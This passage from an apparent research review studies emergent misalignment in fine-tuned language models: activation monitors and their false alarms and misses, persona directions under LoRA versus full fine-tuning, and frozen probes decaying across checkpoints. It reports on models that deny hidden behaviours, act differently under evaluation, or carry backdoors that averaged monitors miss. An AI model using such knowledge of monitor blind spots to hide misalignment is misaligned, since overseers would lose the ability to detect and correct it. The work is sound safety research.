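Longer training makes the main axis even less useful. In 626-step training runs on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, misalignment stayed below 6%, but an alarm based only on the axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the step count and the average drift per step cut the false-alarm rate to zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. With these additions, the alarm also detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice.

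The axis may track how far the model has moved from its trained role as an assistant. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded activations as models played 275 characters. The first component separated roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, from roles such as ghost and demon. Any narrow training might weaken the assistant role, which would explain why training on maths moves some models along the same axis as training on harmful advice. But Lu and colleagues tested no fine-tuned models, so this remains a conjecture. They also needed between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of the variation among characters, so a persona can change in other directions too.

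### Timing and misaligned starting points

The activation monitor usually did not detect misalignment before it affected behaviour. In 16 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm and the dangerous behaviour first appeared at the same checkpoint. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four, and the mean lead was 0.4 training steps. The lead was longer in some cases, averaging ten steps for Llama on financial advice.

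This is roughly as expected, because the team trained the monitor to predict the current misalignment rate, not a future one. The measurements were also coarse. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a lead of a few steps would often be missed, and a rate estimated from 72 answers is noisy. If the true rate is 6%, the estimate has a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points. The monitor's practical advantage is that it needs no generated answers or judge, and it can indicate when a full behavioural test is worthwhile.

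Calibration takes substantial resources, however, and the data has to include examples of misalignment. In one test, the team calibrated the monitor without any harmful advice and then tested it on advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included reckless sports stories. Without those stories it missed 68%, because the data then contained no dangerous examples for Qwen and Gemma. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models detected every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but a random forest calibrated in the same way missed all of them in Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating on that model's own runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%.

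The original monitor raised no alarms at any threshold from 5% to 30% on models that were already misaligned when training began. It probably failed because it measures displacement from the starting checkpoint. If that checkpoint is already misaligned, m₀ contains the harmful shift, and subtracting m₀ removes that shift from the measurement. Recalibration helped only partly. With both the alarm and the definition of danger set at 22%, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones. At 15% or below, it flagged every checkpoint.

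### What an average over prompts can hide

Each of these drift vectors is an average over 115 prompts, so it does not show how differently the individual prompts move. The 78.6% figure therefore describes how training runs differ from one another. It does not show that a single run moves every prompt in the same direction. Showing that would require the common share and the participation ratio for individual prompts.

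Such an average also misses changes that appear only with a rare cue, as it misses backdoors. The GPT-4o model that became misaligned mainly when asked for Python strings might well pass such a test. Nghiem and colleagues exclude deliberately hidden backdoors from their claims, along with models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

Sparse autoencoders show the change in more detail, although they do not settle how many directions it has. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on good and bad advice about medicine, law and security. They compared the average activity of each autoencoder feature on 44 prompts. Between 7% and 27% of the features shifted, which is more than 9,000 even in the smallest autoencoders. A small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total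 shift.

Many features can shift between two models even if the drift has one main direction. The smaller autoencoders have about 131,000 features in spaces of roughly 4,000 dimensions, so the features must overlap, and adding one fixed vector to every activation would change many of them at once. The count of shifted features also includes any feature with a non-zero shift, and a feature that is active at all on the 44 prompts will almost always differ slightly between two models. The count therefore partly reflects how many features the prompts activate.

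The steering results are harder to reconcile with a single direction that controls misalignment. Most of the 200 features that rose most had no apparent connection to alignment, and a feature's rank did not predict its effect when Vetter and colleagues steered with it. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, ranked only between 87th and 120th. Amplifying it in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

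Of the 126 features selected for testing, 25 could induce misalignment by themselves, while randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never did. The three most effective features in Gemma 2 9B each led to a different kind of bad answer: fantasies of world domination, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. So even if drift is largest along one axis, several directions can produce misaligned behaviour, and the most effective of them may contribute little to the overall drift.

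### Higher ranks and full fine-tuning

LoRA limits each weight update to a few directions, so the main axis could be a side effect of the training method. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues repeated some runs at ranks 4, 16 and 128. The axis barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.94 with the rank-16 axis, while the average misalignment rate rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Each combination had only one seed, but low rank does not seem to be the reason for the shared axis.

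The test runs were also repeated with full fine-tuning. On financial advice and misinformation, the cosine similarity between the resulting drift in trait space and the drift from LoRA was at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98. Adding these runs to the calibration set rotated the main axis by 8.5 degrees and reduced its share of the variance from 78.6% to 69.3%.

Under LoRA, the models kept moving along the axis for about 60 steps, but under full fine-tuning they stopped within the first ten, after which their position on it no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. The seven-trait monitor, still calibrated on LoRA runs, raised no false alarms but missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, and a random forest using only the axis missed 34.8%. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the seven-trait monitor's misses to 8.9%, but the team could choose that value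 only because they had the test labels.

For these two harmful datasets, the training method changed the speed of drift much more than its direction. However, Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code moved a larger Qwen model in opposite directions along a persona axis.

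## The case that the direction of drift depends on how the model is fine-tuned

If the reversal that Drake and Eberstadt found between LoRA and full fine-tuning holds generally, a linear probe that works for one training method could fail for another, even when the data and starting weights are the same.

### Insecure code under two training methods

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of the open model Qwen2.5-32B. The base version has only been pretrained, while the instruct version has also been trained to follow instructions and behave well. They trained each version on the original insecure-code data and, as a control, on secure answers to the same requests. They did this with both rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning, giving eight combinations.

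Their persona axis is the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers from misaligned LoRA models, in the later layers. They computed the cosine between each model's checkpoint displacement and this axis. To measure behaviour, they sampled 800 answers to the usual eight questions and reported the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

After LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, 3.4% of the instruct model's answers and 1.8% of the base model's were misaligned. After full fine-tuning, the rates were 0.3% and 0.1%, no higher than expected from training on secure code. The drift's cosines with the persona axis were +0.11 and +0.15 after LoRA, but −0.10 and −0.07 after full fine-tuning. The difference in behaviour between the two methods held across four seeds. When the learning rate was varied fivefold and training ran for up to three passes through the data,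 at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning.

These cosines are small. The square of a cosine is the share of a displacement's squared length that lies along the axis, so at +0.11 the persona axis accounts for only about 1% of the drift. A linear probe on the displacement could still easily tell insecure-code runs from secure-code runs. Over five seeds, LoRA on insecure code moved the instruct model 7.9 ± 1.2 units along the axis, compared with 0.4 ± 1.2 for secure code.

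The negative cosines are less informative, because full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the instruct model away from the persona. Over four seeds, the cosine averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, a difference well within the noise. Moving away from the persona is therefore a general effect of full fine-tuning in this model. The experiment shows that the same data can cause harmful drift under one method and not the other. It does not show harmful drift reversing direction, since the fully fine-tuned models behaved well.

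The axis may also favour LoRA. It came from LoRA models, including some whose drift was then measured along it, so it could contain features specific to LoRA. Full fine-tuning on insecure code produced too few misaligned answers to build a separate axis for comparison.

### Misalignment falls as rank rises

If limited capacity makes LoRA rely on the persona, raising the rank should weaken the effect. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on insecure code with the instruct model.

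| Training | Cosine with persona axis | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

At rank 8, 7.4% of all answers were misaligned, a rate between those for ranks 1 and 32. The last column matters because models trained on code often answer unrelated questions with code, which hardly ever counts as misaligned. From rank 1 to rank 64, the misalignment rate falls eightfold among all answers and fivefold among prose answers, so more frequent code replies explain only part of the fall.

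Each rank had only one run, and results can vary a lot between seeds. In one repeat of the LoRA training with a different seed, only 1 of 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned. A low rate at one rank could therefore be due to chance, although a steady fall across four ranks is harder to explain that way.

Drake and Eberstadt argue that full fine-tuning is not just LoRA with a very high rank, since the cosine stayed positive at every rank they tried. But the highest rank they tried was 64, and the cosine was still falling at that point, so a higher rank might have taken it below zero.

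A second test supports their argument better. They broke the full fine-tuning update into components and kept only the largest ones. These components moved the model away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.12 for the single largest component and −0.08 for the top 32, while rank-32 LoRA gave +0.14 on the same prompts. If the full update were a LoRA-like change with extra detail on top, its largest components should have moved the model towards the persona.

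The pattern also depends on model size. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code left misalignment at about 2% or less at every rank.

### Reusing a persona or building a dedicated solution

To explain the contrast, Drake and Eberstadt argue that the model already has a direction for a malicious character, who is somewhat more likely to write insecure code. A low-rank update can make only a few kinds of change, so strengthening that direction is an easy way to fit the data, but this also produces broad misalignment. A full update has enough freedom to learn insecure coding directly, without the malicious character.

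They tested this by pushing activations along the persona axis and measuring how the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving towards the persona helped the model predict the code. A random direction had a slope near zero. After full fine-tuning, the persona's slope was only −0.004, which fits the idea that the model no longer needed the persona.

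However, the slope on secure code was −0.37 before fine-tuning, about 70% as steep, so most of the benefit was unrelated to security flaws. LoRA on secure code also hardly moved the model along the axis, even though moving it would have reduced its loss. The shortcut explanation does not by itself explain why training took the shortcut in one case and not in the other.

Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints, from step 11 to the end of training, to check whether the model briefly used the persona during full fine-tuning and then stopped. Misalignment peaked at 0.75% at step 11, when the secure-code control was at 0.88%. They found no temporary rise, but they would have missed one that began and ended within the first ten steps.

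There is less evidence that full fine-tuning built a dedicated solution. By the end of training, the model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on secure code. Averaged over the eight checkpoints, the rates were 9.9% and 8.5%. The first model's code scored lower for security at almost every checkpoint, so the model had learned something from the data, but perhaps not much. If it learned little insecure coding, it would have had little need for a shortcut.

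The same problem affects a test of whether the size of the update matters. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and misalignment stayed near 1% or below. But even the weakest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, and stronger ones cut it to zero. These runs therefore cannot show how a model would behave if it learned the task through a small update.

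### Bad medical advice

Full fine-tuning still caused emergent misalignment with some datasets. After training on bad medical advice, 22.1% of the instruct model's answers and 21.3% of the base model's were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. A 7B model trained on the same bad advice gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time.

One possible reason is that bad medical advice is more explicitly harmful than insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt had each dataset rated for explicit harm and compared the ratings with misalignment after full fine-tuning. They also measured how strongly each finished model's training loss depended on the persona.

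| Training data | Explicit harm rating | Misaligned answers | Size of the loss slope along the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Reckless sports stories | 66 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

How explicitly harmful a dataset is does not predict its place in the order, since the most explicit dataset caused less than a third as much misalignment as the medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the effect depends on how far the natural way of fitting the data is from broad misalignment. Bad advice is close, so a model that learns it becomes broadly misaligned whatever the method. Insecure code is further away, so it causes misalignment only when limited capacity makes the persona a useful shortcut.

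The loss slope ranks the four datasets correctly, but an unrelated measure would do so by chance once in 24 tries. The slopes also come from models that had finished training. If a model had come to rely on a persona, its loss would depend on that persona, so the slope may reflect misalignment that has already developed. When Drake and Eberstadt tried to measure distance directly from activations, the measure barely distinguished medical advice from code. Each dataset had only one run per model version.

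GPT-4o is an apparent counterexample. Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code made it broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt, who describe that work as using full fine-tuning throughout, suggest that insecure code may lie closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen. That is possible, but outsiders cannot measure the distance in GPT-4o, and the explanation is difficult to refute if a different distance can be assumed for each model.

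Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, which fits the proposed ordering. But they attributed the gap to how they had generated the advice and to the models' tendency to answer in code, not to anything special about programming. In their experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is further evidence against explicit harm as the main factor.

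For data close to misalignment, the account predicts that learning the task better should make a model more misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report LoRA experiments that fit this prediction in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well but was clearly less misaligned.

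All the main experiments on method and rank used Qwen2.5. In a smaller check, Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code. It learned to write insecure code, doing so about 21% of the time compared with 10% for the control, but misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. The shortcut may therefore be specific to certain models.

### Adding, removing and opposing the persona

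To test whether the persona direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The base model gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000 with a direction from the misaligned instruct model, 18 with a random direction of the same length, and 11 with no intervention. In the other test, a model trained on secure code gave 67 misaligned answers with a direction from the misaligned base model and 1 with a random direction.

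Across three seeds, the transplant produced an average of 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was small but appeared on all eight questions. Transplanting the direction between models rules out the possibility that it works only together with other changes from the same fine-tuning run.

Full fine-tuning on insecure code caused too little misalignment for a removal test, so Drake and Eberstadt used a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In a single training run, removing that model's own persona direction from a band of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction had no effect, and removing the persona direction found in the insecure-code models did not help. Full fine-tuning can therefore produce misalignment that depends on a persona direction, but a probe fitted to one harmful dataset may use the wrong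 direction for another.

Pushing a model away from its persona during training increased misalignment in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt. They subtracted the persona direction from a 7B model's activations while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and average misalignment over three seeds rose from 24% to 50%. When they subtracted random directions of the same size instead, misalignment was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

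One possible explanation is that training compensated for the steering. Suppose that fitting the data requires a position z on the persona axis. If steering subtracts c from every activation, the weights must supply z + c to reach z. When the steering stops, the model remains at z + c, further towards the persona than it would be if it had been trained without steering. In one seed, doubling the steering strength raised misalignment from 38% to 51%, as this explanation predicts.

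By the same reasoning, pushing a model towards the persona during training should leave it no more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they did so during full fine-tuning on insecure code, although they used only one seed. They read the result as evidence that misalignment from full fine-tuning involves more than movement along one direction. They may be right, but compensation alone could explain the result.

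Unlike steering, projecting the direction out during training sets the activation's component along it to zero whatever the weights are, so changes to the weights cannot restore that component. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. They have not compared projection with steering on the same data, model and training method, so the operation may not be the only reason the results differ.

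### One persona direction or several

Because removal with the insecure-code direction failed, it is unclear how much the persona directions from different datasets have in common. Drake and Eberstadt compared four of these directions, from code, medical advice, financial advice and sports stories. The ordinary cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57, which suggests substantial overlap.

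But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any two differences in means are likely to share the high-variance directions. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If activations normally have a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, dividing by these gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the apparent overlap came entirely from the more variable coordinate.

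After whitening, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell to 0.04. The code and medical advice directions overlapped most, at 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. By comparison, code directions from different training seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace, in which each dataset has mostly its own direction.

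The training method does not explain these differences. The code direction came from LoRA and the other three from full fine-tuning, yet the strongest overlap was between the code direction and one of the other three. Among these misaligned models, the data seems to have influenced the persona direction more than the method did.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for the shared part in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processes the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. For each of four subject areas, the four main directions of this difference form a subspace.

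These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Projecting out the shared subspace during LoRA training on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace made no difference. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the subspace matters, but the projection also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The projection may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless character, or it may have just kept the model from learning the harmful advice. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a trained model may have other ways to express misalignment.

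The two studies seem to disagree about three datasets that both used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that LoRA models trained on medical, financial and sports data shifted in very similar ways (0.90 similarity, compared with 0.11 for random updates). Drake and Eberstadt found whitened cosines of only 0.04 to 0.12 between the persona directions for those datasets.

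However, the first study compared checkpoint displacement vectors, while the second compared vectors for the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Models can move in nearly the same direction overall and still differ in what separates their misaligned answers from their aligned ones. The studies also differed in training method, model size and whitening, so the cause of their disagreement is uncertain.

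### Why drift looks alike in trait space

The distinction between overall movement and its harmful part may also help explain why Nghiem and colleagues found such similar drift under LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their experiment differed from Drake and Eberstadt's in several ways.

| | Drake and Eberstadt | Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-32B | Four models with 7–9 billion parameters |
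| Harmful data in the comparison | Insecure code | Financial advice and misinformation |
| Misaligned after full fine-tuning | Below 1% | 17–37% |
| LoRA | Rank 32, all linear layers | Rank 16, attention queries and values only |
| Measure of drift | One persona axis, from misaligned answers | Seven trait directions, from system prompts |

The difference in training data alone may explain the disagreement. Nghiem and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any model on insecure code, the only harmful dataset for which Drake and Eberstadt saw the reversal. Both methods produced misaligned models in the runs Nghiem and colleagues compared, so it is unsurprising that both moved the models in a similar direction. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen on bad medical advice, it also moved towards misalignment, and much further than it moved along an unrelated axis.

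The effects of rank fit the same explanation. Misalignment rose with rank in the smaller models, in tests that included bad medical advice, but fell with rank in the larger Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code. If harmful advice is close to misalignment, extra capacity makes a model more misaligned by helping it learn the advice. Extra capacity makes the persona shortcut less useful if insecure code is further from misalignment.

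Model size could also matter. The 7B and 14B Qwen models did not become misaligned on insecure code at any LoRA rank, so a study of models that small might have missed the reversal even with the same data.

The choice of axis could also reconcile these findings. Drake and Eberstadt also measured drift along an alignment axis, the mean activation of the original instruct model minus that of the base model. A model that moves in the negative direction is moving back towards its state before instruction training. All four kinds of instruct run moved this way, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80.

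| Training of the instruct model | Distance along alignment axis | Cosine with persona axis |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −59 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, secure code | −62 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −123 | −0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −117 | −0.05 |

The alignment axis therefore accounts for 56–64% of the squared length of these displacements, compared with about 1% for the persona axis. Full fine-tuning moved the model about twice as far as LoRA, but in similar proportions. Harmful and harmless code had almost the same effect along this axis.

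The format of the training data may be part of the reason. Drake and Eberstadt used plain text without the special markers that the instruct model normally sees in a conversation, and any training in that format might weaken the model's instruction training. The base model had no instruction training to weaken, and its runs showed no consistent movement along the axis.

These figures limit how much the two methods' displacements could have differed in direction. For insecure code, movement along the alignment axis contributes 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60, to the cosine between the LoRA and full fine-tuning displacements. The opposite movements along the persona axis subtract only about 0.01. The remaining directions could bring the total to anywhere from 0.20 to 0.97. Two models can therefore drift in almost the same direction while moving opposite ways along the persona axis.

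The main axis in trait space may largely reflect this shared movement. Drift along it lowers helpfulness and harmlessness, which instruction training is meant to build, and harmless maths training also moved some models along it. Computing the alignment axis for one of the smaller models and comparing it with that model's drift would test this directly. But the shared movement cannot be the whole explanation, because the seven separate trait scores distinguished harmful from harmless training well.

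A linear probe that scores models by how far they move can rank a harmless model as more dangerous than a misaligned one. In Qwen2.5-32B, a probe along the alignment axis would score the fully fine-tuned secure-code model at 117 and the misaligned LoRA model at 59.

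## Whether a probe keeps working from one checkpoint to the next

A frozen probe, such as a persona axis, is useful for tracking a model through training only if its direction keeps its meaning as the weights change. Researchers test this by applying an old probe to a later checkpoint, or by fitting a new probe there and measuring the angle between the two probes' directions. Results range from probes whose performance fell to chance to a direction that still worked after harmful fine-tuning.

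### Decay and repair in a small model

Dingeto reported the steepest decline, with probe performance falling close to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. The models appear to have been 8-layer transformers with 256 coordinates per activation, trained from scratch on 120,000 synthetic stories. Each story filled a template's slots with details such as a character's name, a place and an object. The probe had to identify which value filled a slot, using one activation from a middle layer.

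The activations still contained this information. Dingeto ran the same texts through two models to collect about 7,000 pairs of activations, then fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one model's activations to the other's. Applying the map restored the old probe's original performance in all nine cases, including some that paired models trained from different random seeds.

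The map undoes Aₖ and bₖ from the earlier equation. Dingeto tried maps with less freedom to see what kind of change Aₖ was. A pure rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64, which also stretches or skews the space. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, so correcting along a few directions was not enough.

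The evidence for this breakdown comes from three cases, only one of which compares an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same run. The other two compare different seeds, which would not be expected to share coordinates anyway. The models were also still being trained from scratch. If their runs were about as long as others in the same paper, which lasted 3,000 steps, then 1,500 steps was about half of their training. A short fine-tune of a finished model may affect the probe much less.

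A probe can also fail because the model has lost the information, which no map can restore. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, with extra classifiers that kept 64 chosen words easy to decode, then fine-tuned it on web text without the classifiers. A new probe at each checkpoint identified which of these words appeared eight tokens earlier. Accuracy fell from 99% at the start of fine-tuning to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% in a control model. Rotation can't explain the drop, because each checkpoint had its own probe. The classifiers had made the words unusually easy to decode, and that effect faded once they were removed.

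### Frozen probes on updated chat models

In a test closer to ordinary use, Duan fitted linear probes at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, had little effect. In each of three families of quantisation methods, at most 3.3% of cases lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. That share was 43% after rank-16 LoRA and 54% after LoRA on a quantised model. About one in seven of the fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

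The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
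| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |

These figures include the quantised models, where little changed. Among the fine-tuned models alone, more than 80% of the personal-information probes lost at least 0.05, compared with at most 12% of the refusal probes.

For rare events, the recall column matters most. The harmful-request probe's AUROC fell by 0.024, but its recall fell by 10 percentage points with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. Someone who checked only AUROC after an update would conclude that the probe had barely changed.

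Part of the difference between the probes comes from how well they worked to begin with. If scores follow a normal distribution within each class, an AUROC can be converted into a distance between the two classes. The high-stakes and harmful-request probes both lost about 12% of this distance, although their shares of large drops differ. The refusal probe lost 8%. The personal-information probe lost about 31%, so its weak starting point is not the whole explanation. Duan suggests that such a probe picks up fine details of the text, which may lie along directions where activations vary little and which training easily displaces.

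New probes that Duan fitted on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The alternative was a map fitted on pairs of activations without labels, as in Dingeto's experiment. Of 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by a lenient criterion that required recovering only half of the loss. But the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Shuffled pairs and random rotations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the activations correctly.

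### How far the directions turn

Nabi found an average cosine of 0.45 between directions before and after reinforcement learning, and the figure was almost the same whether the directions came from fitted probes or differences in means. Some of this change in direction may have little to do with training. Within the original model, the two methods' directions both separated the maths prompts from the factual questions perfectly, yet their average cosine was only 0.85. When classes are this far apart, the exact choice of direction is partly arbitrary. But 0.45 is much lower, so training probably accounts for most of the change.

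The old probe may still work well at the average cosine of 0.45. Nabi reports a best accuracy of 99.75% in the original model, which corresponds to classes about 5.6 standard deviations apart. If training rotated that gap without changing its size, and activations varied equally in every direction, the old probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.96 at the average cosine and about 0.75 at the lowest, 0.17. Applying the old probe to the new model would show how well it actually works.

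The rotation of a concept's direction between checkpoints is separate from its rotation between the layers of a single model. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied rotation between layers and found a mean cosine of only 0.285 between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers in which it forms.

Pretraining gives a much longer interval to measure. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Pythia-70m at step 3,000 and applied it at step 143,000. Its explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, which is worse than always guessing the mean activation. Applying a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73.

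The size of that rotation can be converted into an average cosine. For a rotation matrix R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and tr(R)/d is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. McCann reports a distance of 16.81 with d = 512, which gives an average cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees. For models trained from different seeds the distance was 32, which gives a cosine of zero. Even 140,000 steps of pretraining therefore left the model's coordinates far closer to the original ones than a new seed would have.

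A low average cosine doesn't necessarily mean a detector will break, because the fitted rotation is nearly arbitrary in directions where activations hardly vary. In a tiny model trained to check brackets, McCann found a rotation at the input that implies an average cosine of about 0.15, yet the old autoencoder still explained at least 90% of the variance there.

The two rotation results also rest on different measures of success. In Pythia, rotation recovered about 90% of the lost explained variance, while in Dingeto's models it recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Explained variance depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, but a probe may depend on a direction in which they vary less. Explained variance can also fall far below zero, which makes a partial repair look large.

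Some evidence suggests that ordinary post-training involves more than rotation. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions by measuring the cosine distance between every pair of prompts. A pure rotation would leave these distances unchanged, but their rank correlation before and after tuning averaged about 0.75, so the prompts' relative positions had changed. A constant shift could cause some of this change, because cosine distances depend on where the origin is.

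### An honesty direction that still worked

The best evidence for a lasting direction comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. One version of the system prompt ended by telling the model to report the mistake truthfully, and the other ended by telling it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each answer, fitted a logistic regression to separate honest from dishonest answers, and used its weights as the honesty direction.

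Herbster and colleagues then used the direction from the aligned model to steer a version that had become emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered honesty from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Their method changes only tokens whose projection onto the direction falls below a threshold, and moves that projection to a fixed target. Honesty rose to 79.4%, or to 74.6% with a variant that reflects the projection across the threshold.

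They conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that the old direction still has a strong causal effect. Steering can work even after a direction has turned a long way, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found with their earliest persona vectors. If the honesty direction had turned by 60 degrees, a push along the old direction would still move activations half as far along the new one, and a stronger push could make up the difference.

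Steering raised the misaligned model's honesty well above the 56.3% that the aligned model scored without steering, so it did more than reverse the effect of fine-tuning. Steering the aligned model in the same way raised its honesty to 81.2%, only slightly more than the misaligned model reached. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning left the direction usable for control. One could test the direction as a probe by using it to score honest and dishonest answers from the misaligned model and computing the AUROC.

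The direction also worked on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator that could steer the models along this direction uncovered the hidden behaviour in about 80–90% of cases, compared with about 40% using the honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark. The result therefore holds for more than one fine-tuned model, though it again concerns control rather than detection.

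### What decides how long a probe lasts

The length of training between checkpoints affects whether a probe keeps working, but the number of steps is a poor measure of that training. In McCann's bracket-checking model, an old autoencoder still explained 90–95% of the variance after 28,000 steps late in training, whereas 1,500 steps were enough to ruin Dingeto's probes. The two tests differ, and so do the stages of training. Learning rates usually fall towards the end of a run, as they did in the bracket-checking model, so each late step changes the weights less. In fine-tuning, much of the change can happen early, as it did in Nghiem and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models.

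Whether a probe keeps working also depends on the training method. Quantisation is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, and it leaves activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning isn't designed to preserve those outputs, and Duan's results show that even a rank-16 update can make a probe unreliable. He did not test full fine-tuning, which can move a model further than LoRA does and moved Qwen2.5-32B the opposite way along the persona axis.

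*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides evidence on full fine-tuning, though from the weights. It measures how far a weight matrix's leading singular vectors, the directions the matrix amplifies most, rotate when Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models are fine-tuned on mathematics. Adding a penalty for changing how the matrix acts on its 768 leading directions reduced the rotation and kept average activations on test prompts closer to the original model's.

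The models trained with the penalty learned mathematics at least as well as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, their average scores were 39.2 and 37.8, respectively. At least some of the rotation was therefore unnecessary for the task. The penalty might also keep a frozen probe accurate for longer, but that needs to be tested with probes.

Probes seem safest to reuse in early layers. In Nabi's comparison, the old and new probe directions stayed close in the earliest layers, diverged most around layer 15 of 28, and partly realigned towards the end. The average cosine between a prompt's old and new activations, however, fell from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.49 in the last, so the layer where activations change most is not necessarily the one where a particular probe's direction changes most. In Duan's models, LoRA damaged probes at most depths, and LoRA on a quantised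 model damaged them most in the middle layers.

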